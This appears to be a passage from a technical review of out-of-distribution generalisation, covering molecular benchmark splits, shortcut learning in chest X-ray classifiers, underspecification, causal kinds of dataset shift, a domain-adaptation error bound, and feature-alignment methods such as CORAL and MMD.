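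The usual measure of similarity between molecules A and B is the Tanimoto coefficient of their fingerprints:

T(A, B) = (number of bits set in both) / (number of bits set in at least one)

It is 1 for identical fingerprints and 0 for fingerprints with nothing in common. A scaffold split puts no limit on this number.

Guo and colleagues propose splitting the molecules by cluster instead. They compress the fingerprints into a few dimensions with UMAP, group the molecules into seven clusters, and hold out one cluster at a time. They use data on how strongly 33,118 molecules inhibit the growth of 60 cancer cell lines. Their main score is the hit rate, the share of molecules predicted to be active that are actually active.

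In a single run on one cell line, linear regression and a random forest had hit rates of about 80% on the scaffold split and 0% on the UMAP split. GEM had the lowest hit rate of the three on the scaffold split, but on the UMAP split it was the only one above zero, at 11.9%. The choice of split changed which model looked best, but one run is weak evidence for the size of the drop. A molecule was classed as active if its predicted potency passed a fixed cut-off, so if few molecules passed, the hit rate depends on a handful of cases.

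Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester fixed this weakness in their larger study, *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (2025), by counting each model's 100 highest-scoring molecules as its predicted actives, which is closer to what a laboratory could afford to test. They trained 8,400 models and compared four kinds of split. UMAP splits were the hardest, followed by splits based on Butina clustering, an older method. Scaffold splits came third and were only slightly harder than random ones. This ordering is much better supported than the fall from 80% to zero.

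*KinDEL* (2024), which presents a dataset of potential inhibitors of enzymes called kinases, avoids scaffold splits for similar reasons. Its compounds have about 300,000 scaffolds, many of which occur only once, and the most common one is plain benzene.

A harder split isn't always more realistic, however. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports two criticisms that Walters made of UMAP splits: the compressed map keeps only part of the similarity between molecules, and the clusters often differ greatly in size, which can make the scores noisier. Guo and colleagues call a split realistic if its test molecules differ from the training molecules about as much as the compounds in very large modern libraries do. That definition suits a company searching such a library for a new kind of drug, but not a chemist making small changes to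 a compound that already works.

The Lo-Hi benchmark has separate tasks for hit identification ("Hi"), the search for new active compounds, and lead optimisation ("Lo"), in which the test molecules are close relatives of known ones. The Hi splits set an explicit limit on the fingerprint similarity between training and test molecules. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) uses Lo-Hi splits because scaffold splits may leave near-copies in both the training and test sets.

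*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) keeps scaffold groups but deliberately sends the most unusual ones to the test set. Each scaffold s gets a score:

q(s) = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d)

Here r is the distance of the scaffold's typical molecule from the middle of the dataset, d is its mean distance from the ten nearest other scaffolds, and each rank runs from 0 to 1. The groups with the highest scores form the test set, which holds about 20% of the molecules. A control split divides the same groups in the same proportions without using the score. Both splits test models on new scaffolds, so comparing them shows how much accuracy a model loses because the test molecules are remote.

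DrugOOD (Ji and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. It defines domains by target protein, protein family and assay, as well as by molecular structure (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, *BOOM*, 2025). Dividing the data by assay can introduce concept shift.

A time split, which trains a model on older measurements and tests it on newer ones, is perhaps the closest match to real use. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* describes time splits as the gold standard in practice but notes that most public benchmarks do not record the dates needed to create them.

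### Activity cliffs

A familiar structure doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. Two molecules can be nearly identical but have very different properties, and chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. Fan and colleagues looked for pairs with a fingerprint similarity above 0.75 whose lipophilicity differed by more than a factor of ten (1.0 on a logarithmic scale). They put one molecule of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, which gave 290 test molecules.

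A model that copied the near-twin's value would be wrong by more than 1.0 on every one of these molecules. GEM did better, with an error of 0.674. That is only slightly higher than its error of 0.660 on an ordinary scaffold split of the same dataset, although the training sets differed. This suggests that activity cliffs in lipophilicity are not a major obstacle for a good model. They could be a bigger obstacle in predicting protein binding, where a single misplaced atom can stop a molecule from fitting.

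### Extreme property values

Chemists often want a molecule whose property lies outside the known range, such as a material that is denser than any in the training data. *BOOM* tests this case. It covers ten properties that come from quantum-chemical calculations: eight for the roughly 134,000 small molecules of a dataset called QM9, plus density and heat of formation for 10,206 molecules that chemists have actually made. For each property, Antoniuk and colleagues built the test sets in three steps:

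1. They estimated how common each property value is by placing a small bell curve K on every observed value yᵢ and averaging the curves: p(y) = (1/N) Σ K(y − yᵢ).
2. They put the molecules with the lowest p(y) in the OOD test set, taking the lowest 10% for QM9 and the lowest 1,000 molecules for the smaller dataset. These mostly come from the two ends of the range.
3. They drew an in-distribution test set at random from the remaining molecules and used the rest for training.

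They call the result concept or label shift, but it is not concept shift in the sense used here, because the same calculation gives a molecule the same value whichever set it is in.

*BOOM* tests 15 models and, with some additional tests, covers more than 150 combinations of model and task. No model did well on all ten properties. GotenNet, a network that uses the three-dimensional distances between atoms, did best, with the lowest OOD error on seven of them. Its OOD error was still about three times its in-distribution error on average. The table shows how much this ratio varies across six of the properties.

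| Property | In-distribution error | OOD error | Ratio | OOD binned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.00043 | 0.00053 | 1.2 | 0.999 |
| Heat capacity | 0.197 | 0.302 | 1.5 | 0.990 |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 0.0088 | 0.0229 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Heat of formation | 5.44 | 15.54 | 2.9 | 0.946 |
| Density | 0.0070 | 0.0360 | 5.1 | 0.947 |
| Dipole moment | 0.319 | 2.173 | 6.8 | 0.111 |

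R² measures how closely predictions follow the true values, with 1 for a perfect match. R² over the whole OOD set would be misleadingly high, because a model could score well just by telling very high values from very low ones. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute R² separately at each end of the range and average the two results to get what they call binned R².

GotenNet's density predictions have a much larger error on extreme molecules but still follow the true values closely, so they could help a chemist choose which molecules to make. GotenNet's predictions for the HOMO–LUMO gap (the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty orbitals) are nearly useless for extreme molecules. No model had a binned R² above 0.31 for the gap, the dipole moment or the energy of the highest filled orbital.

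#### Why extreme values differ from new structures

A molecule with a new scaffold often has a property value well within the range of the training data, and the model can predict it by combining the effects of familiar fragments. For a molecule with an extreme property value, the model has to predict a number outside that range.

A random forest can't predict a value larger than any in its training data, because it averages training labels. Its error for zero-point vibrational energy was about twenty times higher on the extreme molecules. Neural networks can exceed the training range in principle, but Antoniuk and colleagues found that most of those that performed poorly did not. Plots of their predictions against the true values were S-shaped, because the networks gave extreme molecules values near the edge of the training range but not beyond it.

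Different studies have split the same lipophilicity dataset by scaffold and by extreme values, which allows a rough comparison of the two problems. The scaffold split raised the error of the fingerprint model by only 4%. When Antoniuk and colleagues held out extreme values, the error of a graph network called Chemprop rose from 0.463 to 1.051 and that of a random forest from 0.548 to 1.576. The studies used different models, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

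Some properties are easier to extrapolate than others. Heat capacity and vibrational energy tend to grow with the number of atoms, so a network that adds up contributions from individual atoms can predict them beyond the training range. The HOMO–LUMO gap and the dipole moment depend on how electrons are spread over the whole molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that models fail on such properties because the models' inputs do not explicitly describe the electrons.

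A network not designed for addition can fail to predict even a simple sum. When Fan and colleagues used GEM to predict the molecular weight of out-of-distribution molecules, which is the sum of their atoms' weights, its error was 29.5. They then added a training penalty based on how much the weight should change when one fragment replaces another, and the error fell to 0.007. That change is exact for weight, but the effect of a replacement on solubility varies from molecule to molecule, and the same method only reduced the solubility error from 0.798 to 0.777 on a scaffold split.

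#### Chemical foundation models

*BOOM* also tests three foundation models, ChemBERTa, MoLFormer and Regression Transformer. They read molecules as SMILES strings, which represent molecular graphs as text. Their developers pretrained them on large collections of molecules by hiding parts of the strings and having the models fill them in. Antoniuk and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ten properties, with and without this pretraining.

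Pretraining reduced the average in-distribution error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer, but it barely changed the average out-of-distribution (OOD) error. It also lowered binned R² on the OOD molecules by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer.

These results warrant caution. The three models are small, with 27 to 83 million parameters. Regression Transformer writes its predictions digit by digit and sometimes produced "00913" where the answer was 0.913, so its enormous OOD errors come from how it handles numbers and are weak evidence of how well it learned chemistry. *BOOM* also lists identical OOD errors for MoLFormer and an unrelated network, Graphormer, on nine of the ten properties, which looks like a copying mistake.

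A newer text model, ModernBERT, did much better. For heat capacity, its OOD error was 0.61, compared with 2.77 for the best of the other three, and its binned R² was 0.918. It still predicted the HOMO–LUMO gap and the dipole moment poorly. So a model that reads molecules as text can extrapolate, at least for the easier properties.

The choice of pretraining task also seems to matter. Antoniuk and colleagues pretrained Chemprop on one QM9 property for all the molecules, then fine-tuned it on the training set for another property. OOD predictions improved in every case where the two properties were strongly correlated, but became significantly worse when the correlation was below 0.35. Pretraining a model to fill in gaps in a string did not help, perhaps because that task has little to do with a molecule's dipole moment.

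Tuning was less effective. Antoniuk and colleagues tried 50 random settings of Chemprop for each property and kept the one with the lowest error on the OOD test set itself, which a developer could not do in practice. The error fell by 60% for density and 50% for vibrational energy, but did not improve meaningfully overall. Adding some molecules with extreme property values to the training set improved predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties, but those values were then no longer outside the training range.

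### Wildlife photographs, satellite images and code

Models also lose accuracy in fields outside medicine and chemistry. The table gives more ERM results from Koh and colleagues, who only included datasets, like the tumour slides, that showed large drops.

| Task | What is new at test time | Measure | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
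| Classify land use in satellite images | Years | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Find wheat heads in field photos | Countries | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Complete Python code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names (%) | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The camera-trap model has to recognise 182 species. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species, then averages the scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was about a third lower on new cameras, even though the training photos came from more than 200 other cameras. New cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and the mix of animals, so both the images and the label frequencies change.

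The land-use model was trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy in the worst region also fell by about a third. The code-completion model lost only a tenth of its accuracy on new repositories, possibly because Python's grammar and popular libraries are the same everywhere.

The measured loss on wheat also depends on the choice of comparison. A model trained on European fields correctly found 77.1% of wheat heads in new photos from the same sessions and 51.2% in photos from North America and Australia, an apparent loss of 26 points. Koh and colleagues also trained a model with half of the test photos added to the training data and tested it on the other half. Measured against that model, the loss was 13.7 points. About half of the apparent loss therefore seems to come from harder photos, for instance of fields where the wheat grows more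 densely. The loss also varied widely by site, and was 1.2 points at Saskatoon in Canada but 31 points in one set of photos from Maricopa in the United States.

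## Why do models fail on distributions they were not trained on?

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital for at least four reasons. It may rely on a shortcut that worked only at the training hospitals. Training may have arbitrarily selected one of many predictors that looked equally good. The new hospital's images may be unlike any in the training set, or the relation between image and label may differ there. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

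### Shortcuts

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a dataset. At A, 400 show pneumonia (40%), and at B only 20 do (2%). Suppose also that a classifier detects only which hospital took each X-ray, perhaps from the typeface of the date stamp. It gives every X-ray from A the same high pneumonia score and every X-ray from B the same low one.

The classifier's AUC is the share of pairs it gets right when each of the 420 X-rays with pneumonia is paired with each of the 1,580 without. It gets a pair right if it gives the X-ray with pneumonia the higher score, and a tie counts as half.

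| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 400 × 980 = 392,000 | Right |
| From A | From A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | Tie |
| From B | From B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie |
| From B | From A | 20 × 600 = 12,000 | Wrong |

AUC = (392,000 + ½ × 259,600) / 663,600 ≈ 0.79

Within either hospital, the model gives every X-ray the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. A random held-out sample of the pooled X-rays would not expose the problem, because it would contain the same two hospitals in about the same proportions, so it would also give an AUC of about 0.79.

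Using the hospital as well as the lungs lowers the risk that ERM minimises on the pooled data, because the same lungs imply different probabilities of pneumonia at A and B. Suppose a pattern in the lungs is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At A, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the lungs are 400 to 600, so the pattern raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. At B, the odds start at 20 to 980, so the same pattern raises the probability to only 6%.

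*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the predictor that developers want can't achieve the lowest risk on the training distribution. One example is a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, so even the best possible predictor on those data would use the ink. In practice, the network would have to help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn a mark.

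#### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in acquisition, processing or image compression could explain this.

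The risk remains even when a model is trained at a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two units used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

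These results show that the information is available, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. The prevalence experiment by Zech and colleagues is better evidence that it does. Concentrating the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai raised the AUC on the pooled test set and lowered it in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance, to a prevalence of 9.9% at NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, had the same effect, with an AUC of 0.849 on the pooled test set and 0.683 in Indiana. Two milder imbalances gave 0.650 and 0.703 in Indiana. All four unbalanced models did worse there than the balanced one, which scored 0.732, though the confidence intervals overlap because Indiana had so few cases.

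#### COVID-19 detectors and chest drains

Some early datasets for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme version of the two-hospital example, as if all of A's patients had pneumonia and none of B's did. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would then have an AUC of 1. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 X-rays, all taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other pneumonias. When classes are collected separately, any difference between the collections can serve as a shortcut.

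DeGrave and colleagues (2021) looked for such shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, and generative adversarial networks, which can alter an image to show what would change the prediction. According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, they found that the detectors classified most images using regions outside the lungs. *Drop the shortcuts* adds that the detectors may have used the tokens in the X-rays. Zech and colleagues describe heatmaps as inexact, so saliency maps alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the altered images provide a separate check.

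A model may also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest, by inserting a drain. Zech and colleagues note that drains frequently appear in NIH's X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, so a network may learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than the condition. D'Amour and colleagues cite Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) on medical data that contain such traces of a doctor's judgement.

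A test at another hospital might not reveal that a model relies on drains, because doctors use them everywhere. The model could score well on the new hospital's archive and still miss untreated patients in its emergency department. The shift that matters here is between treated and untreated patients, and it can occur within one hospital.

If shortcuts cause part of the loss of accuracy on new data, removing one should improve accuracy there. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tested this with the X-ray view, the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients from front to back because they can't stand, so the view can be correlated with pneumonia. Janizek and colleagues trained a classifier to be invariant to the view, and it did better at outside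 hospitals than both a standard model and earlier methods for handling such confounding.

#### Age, sex and race

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether disease classifiers also use patients' demographics as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, demographic attribute, training algorithm and settings. They froze each network's features and fitted a simple classifier to predict age group, sex or race from them. The features contained a lot of demographic information even though the networks had been trained only to detect disease.

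For each diagnosis, Yang and colleagues measured the difference between demographic groups in the error most likely to delay treatment. For an enlarged heart, this error is the share of affected patients whom the model misses. These fairness gaps were as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight. These correlations don't prove that the models used the demographic information, as the researchers acknowledge, but we would expect to see them if the models did.

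Algorithms that reweight groups or remove demographic information from the features could close the fairness gaps between demographic groups on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of AUC. The improvement often did not carry over to five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A model's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but its fairness in Boston was not a good predictor of its fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, when patients were grouped by age, to −0.50 for pneumothorax, when they were grouped by sex and race.

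A model's fairness can change when a shift harms one group more than another. At Stanford, a model trained on the hospital's X-rays to recognise healthy patients mislabelled sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Among models with an acceptable AUC, the one whose features encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This result is fairly persuasive because it covers 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. The p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, should carry little weight because they appear to come from comparing bootstrap resamples, which researchers can generate in any number.

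Removing demographic information also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues found that models that were fairer in recognising healthy patients had larger differences in calibration between groups. Sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would discard useful evidence.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues point out that identically trained models often fail differently. A shortcut that lowers the risk on the training distribution doesn't explain these differences, because every model trained in the same way should learn it. They attribute the differences to underspecification, meaning that several very different predictors perform equally well on the training data and the usual held-out test.

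In symbols, let F be the set of predictors a network can represent and let R_S be the risk on the source distribution. The predictors that training could reasonably return are

F* = { f in F : R_S(f) is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable }

Training returns one member of F*. If the members behave differently at a new hospital, accuracy there depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

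D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 6% of the population would be infected under the first pair and about 30% under the second. More precise early counts would not help much in choosing between the pairs. That requires outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

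Medical networks that perform similarly on familiar data can also differ on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the networks on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. The AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera (287 against 3,712) would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had similar calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

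A similar test on skin photographs was less convincing. Accuracy varied between ten identically trained networks on some skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of the variation. Only one of the four skin types tested had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The effect is easiest to see with ordinary photographs, where test sets are large. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

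The tumour detectors trained on Camelyon17 also varied widely in accuracy at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten seeds. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 20 points apart, almost as much as the average loss of 22.9 points. This is a less clear example than the retinal networks, because accuracy at the training hospitals also varied, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and some runs were worse detectors everywhere.

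In a structural failure, a developer has to give up some accuracy on the training distribution to get a model that works elsewhere. With underspecification, F* may already contain a model that works better at a new hospital without losing accuracy at the training hospitals, but it is hard to find without data from the new hospital.

Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two apart. A wide spread in accuracy between seeds on a new kind of image suggests underspecification, whereas an equal drop for every seed suggests another cause. The equal drop is weaker evidence because models trained with different seeds may all rely on the same easy feature. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of F*.

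### Missing support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. Some inputs at the new hospital may lie outside the support of the training data. Yang and colleagues used a version of MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, that contains no patients under 18, while about 22% of the X-rays in their Vietnamese dataset come from patients that young. A model trained on the Boston X-rays and tested on the Vietnamese ones has to extrapolate from adult chests to children's.

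If the training data contain too few inputs of some kind, a developer can compensate with importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Suppose 10% of the training patients and 50% of the target patients are under 40. To match the target population, each younger patient in the training set gets a weight of 5 and each older one a weight of about 0.56. But if the training set has no patients under 40, there are none to reweight. Castro and colleagues say that learning under this kind of shift makes sense only if the training data cover the variation in the target population.

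Almost every image differs pixel by pixel from those in the training set, so whether it falls outside the training range depends on which features the model uses. A slide in a new shade of pink is outside the range for a model that relies on colour, but may be well inside it for one that relies on the shape of nuclei. Slides from a new hospital can therefore be further outside the training range for one model than for another, even if both were trained on the same slides.

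The results on Camelyon17 suggest that missing support, meaning gaps in what the training data covers, matters in practice. Adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training set, which had lacked examples of that slide's stain, raised accuracy at that hospital by about 12 points. The slide could also have helped by discouraging a shortcut, so missing support may not account for the whole gain. The clearest example comes from chemistry, where a random forest can't predict a property value beyond the range of its training labels.

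Training data can lack a combination of features even when each feature is present. In the COVID-19 example, the training data include images from both collections and patients of both classes, but no COVID-19 patient from the older collection. The data therefore don't determine whether a model should classify by the lungs or by the marks of the collection when the two disagree. This is one way missing support leads to underspecification.

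### A changed relation between image and label

The correct prediction for the same image can also differ between hospitals. To work out why, Castro and colleagues draw causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to their effects. They use X for the image, Y for the label, Z for the patient's true anatomy and D for the domain.

Whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label depends on where the label came from. To tell which, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone digitally edits the image. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease causes the image (Y → Z → X). They call predicting such a label anticausal because the model infers the cause from its effect. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the scan would change with the edit, so the image causes the label (Z → X → Y) and the prediction task is causal.

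The domain D then gets an arrow to whichever part of the diagram differs between hospitals. This gives five kinds of shift:

| Shift | Direction of prediction | What changes | Example | Remedy according to Castro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z) | Patients' ages | Importance weighting, if the training data cover the new patients |
| Annotation | Causal | P(Y \| X) | Grading policy | Recalibrate labels or annotate again |
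| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y) | Share of patients with the disease | Reweight the classes using the new prevalence |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(Z \| Y) | How the disease affects the anatomy | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X \| Z) | Scanner or protocol | Align images, normalise intensities or harmonise the data |

**Prevalence.** A change in how common a disease is alters P(Y | X) even if the disease looks the same. In the two-hospital example, the same lungs meant a 67% chance of pneumonia at A and 6% at B. At a third hospital with a prevalence of 10%, the correct probability would be 25%. The correction is simple if the developer knows the new prevalence, but the images alone may not reveal it.

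**Annotation practice.** Suppose that in 5% of all images, the radiologists at a new hospital call a finding positive where the radiologists who labelled the training data would have called it negative. A model that copied the original radiologists perfectly would have 95% accuracy on the new hospital's labels. No change to the images or the network would fix this, and the new labels are not necessarily more accurate than the old ones.

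Some well-known tests of transfer include differences in labelling. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* trained models on Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested them on NIH's X-rays. It notes that the two datasets were labelled using separate procedures, which probably made the task harder. Part of any measured drop in performance between them may therefore come from inconsistent labels.

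Labels taken from written reports are particularly difficult to interpret. Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may have known the results of blood tests when writing the report, so the label may not depend on the image alone. If radiologists at another hospital write their reports without those results, the relation between image and label changes even if the images and patients are the same.

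Doctors and researchers decide who enters a dataset. For example, doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a classifier trained on biopsied lesions has few examples of ordinary moles.

When inclusion in a dataset depends on both the image and the disease, it can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. For example, suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 have pneumonia and 100 have a pacemaker. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A hospital archives X-rays only of the 190 people with at least one of them. Of the 100 patients with a pacemaker, 10% have pneumonia. All 90 patients without a pacemaker have pneumonia, since it is the only other reason for being in the archive. A model trained on this archive could learn that the absence of a pacemaker means pneumonia, a rule that is useless in the general population. Real selection is less extreme,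 but it can produce shortcuts in the same way, even without any difference between scanners.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. For a classifier h from a set H, with error rates R_S(h) on the source and R_T(h) on the target:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Δ + λ

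- R_S(h) is the source error, which held-out data from the training hospitals can estimate.
- Δ is the divergence between the two domains. Take any two classifiers in H, and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. Δ is the largest possible difference between the two rates. It depends on the images but not on their labels.
- λ is the error of the best joint predictor, the classifier h* in H for which R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) is smallest. λ is that smallest sum.

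If h is wrong on a target image, then either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most Δ higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. h and h* can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

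The divergence Δ captures changes in the images, including new scanners and types of image absent from the training data, while the joint error λ captures conflicting labels. If two hospitals have identical images and opposite labels, Δ is 0 but λ is 1, because any classifier's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1.

For modern networks, however, the bound is usually too loose to predict a real loss. Suppose H contains one classifier that never reports pneumonia and another that reports it whenever the hospital-identifying network of Zech and colleagues labels an X-ray as NIH's. They disagree on 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and on at most 0.02% of Mount Sinai's, so Δ is at least 0.999 and the bound allows an error rate of 100% at Mount Sinai. The AUC of the actual pneumonia model trained at NIH fell by only 0.055 there. The bound is so loose because Δ depends on whichever pair of classifiers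 in H has the largest difference in disagreement rate between the two hospitals, and the trained model need not resemble either of them.

The other terms, λ and Δ, are also a problem. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, and estimating Δ requires target images, which are unavailable in domain generalisation. A developer can reduce Δ between the training hospitals by making their features look alike, but if this discards signs of disease, λ may grow by more than Δ shrinks.

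### Matching remedies to causes

Balancing prevalence between the training hospitals is the most direct response to a hospital shortcut, and it worked in the experiment by Zech and colleagues. But in the two-hospital example, lowering A's prevalence to B's 2% would mean discarding 388 of A's 400 pneumonia X-rays. Raising B's prevalence to A's 40% by weighting would make each of B's 20 pneumonia X-rays count about 33 times as much as before.

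The table lists what the main kinds of remedy could do in principle.

| Remedy | Causes it could address | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Balance or reweight hospitals and patient groups | Shortcuts that the developer can identify | Missing support, changed labelling |
| Learn features that are the same in every training domain | Shortcuts that vary between those domains | Shortcuts that all of them share, changed labelling |
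| Simulate other stains, scanners or views | Missing support, underspecification and some shortcuts | Changes in prevalence or labelling |
| Pretrain on a much larger and more varied dataset | Missing support, perhaps underspecification | Shortcuts in the fine-tuning data, changed labelling |
| Collect data from the new hospital | Potentially all four | Very little, if the data include enough reliable labels |

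Simulation can't correct for prevalence because, as Castro and colleagues explain, it changes the images but not the labels, so it adds information about how each class can look but not how common it is. Pretraining doesn't guarantee a well-specified model. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a network pretrained on 300 million images, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.1 on standard ones.

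## Does it help to learn features that are the same in every domain?

Learning invariant features can stop a model from relying on a shortcut whose strength varies between the training domains, and it sometimes works well in artificial tests. The theory relies on conditions that often don't hold for hospitals, such as equal disease prevalence at every site or more training domains than shortcuts.

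Methods for learning domain-invariant features treat a network as a feature extractor φ, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Feature alignment methods try to make the distribution of the features, P(φ(X)), the same in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead tries to make the probability of disease given the features, P(Y | φ(X)), the same in every domain.

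### Feature alignment

Feature alignment adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = classification loss + γ × (difference between the domains' features)

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. The main methods differ in how they measure the difference.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For hospitals A and B, Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use the penalty

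(1 / 4d²) × ‖C_A − C_B‖²

Here d is the number of features, C_A and C_B are the two covariance matrices, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between matching entries. Suppose one feature measures how dark a patch is, and B's stain makes every patch three units darker. The covariances at A and B are then identical, so the penalty is zero even though the means differ. Versions for domain generalisation therefore usually add the squared difference between the mean features, ‖m_A − m_B‖², and apply both terms to every pair of training hospitals.

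The classification loss has to stay in the objective because without it a network could reduce any alignment penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose γ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. When they set γ to zero, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times its value with the penalty, so ordinary training did not align the features. Their experiments used unlabelled images from the target domain, which are not available in domain generalisation. There, a developer can only align the training hospitals with each other and hope that images from a new hospital will align too.

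Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general measure. It applies a further transformation ψ to the features and compares the means:

MMD² = ‖(mean of ψ(φ(x)) at A) − (mean of ψ(φ(x)) at B)‖²

If ψ leaves the features unchanged, MMD compares only their means. If ψ adds squares and products of features, MMD also reflects differences in variance and covariance, which is why Sun and Saenko liken CORAL to MMD with a polynomial kernel. For some richer choices of ψ, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

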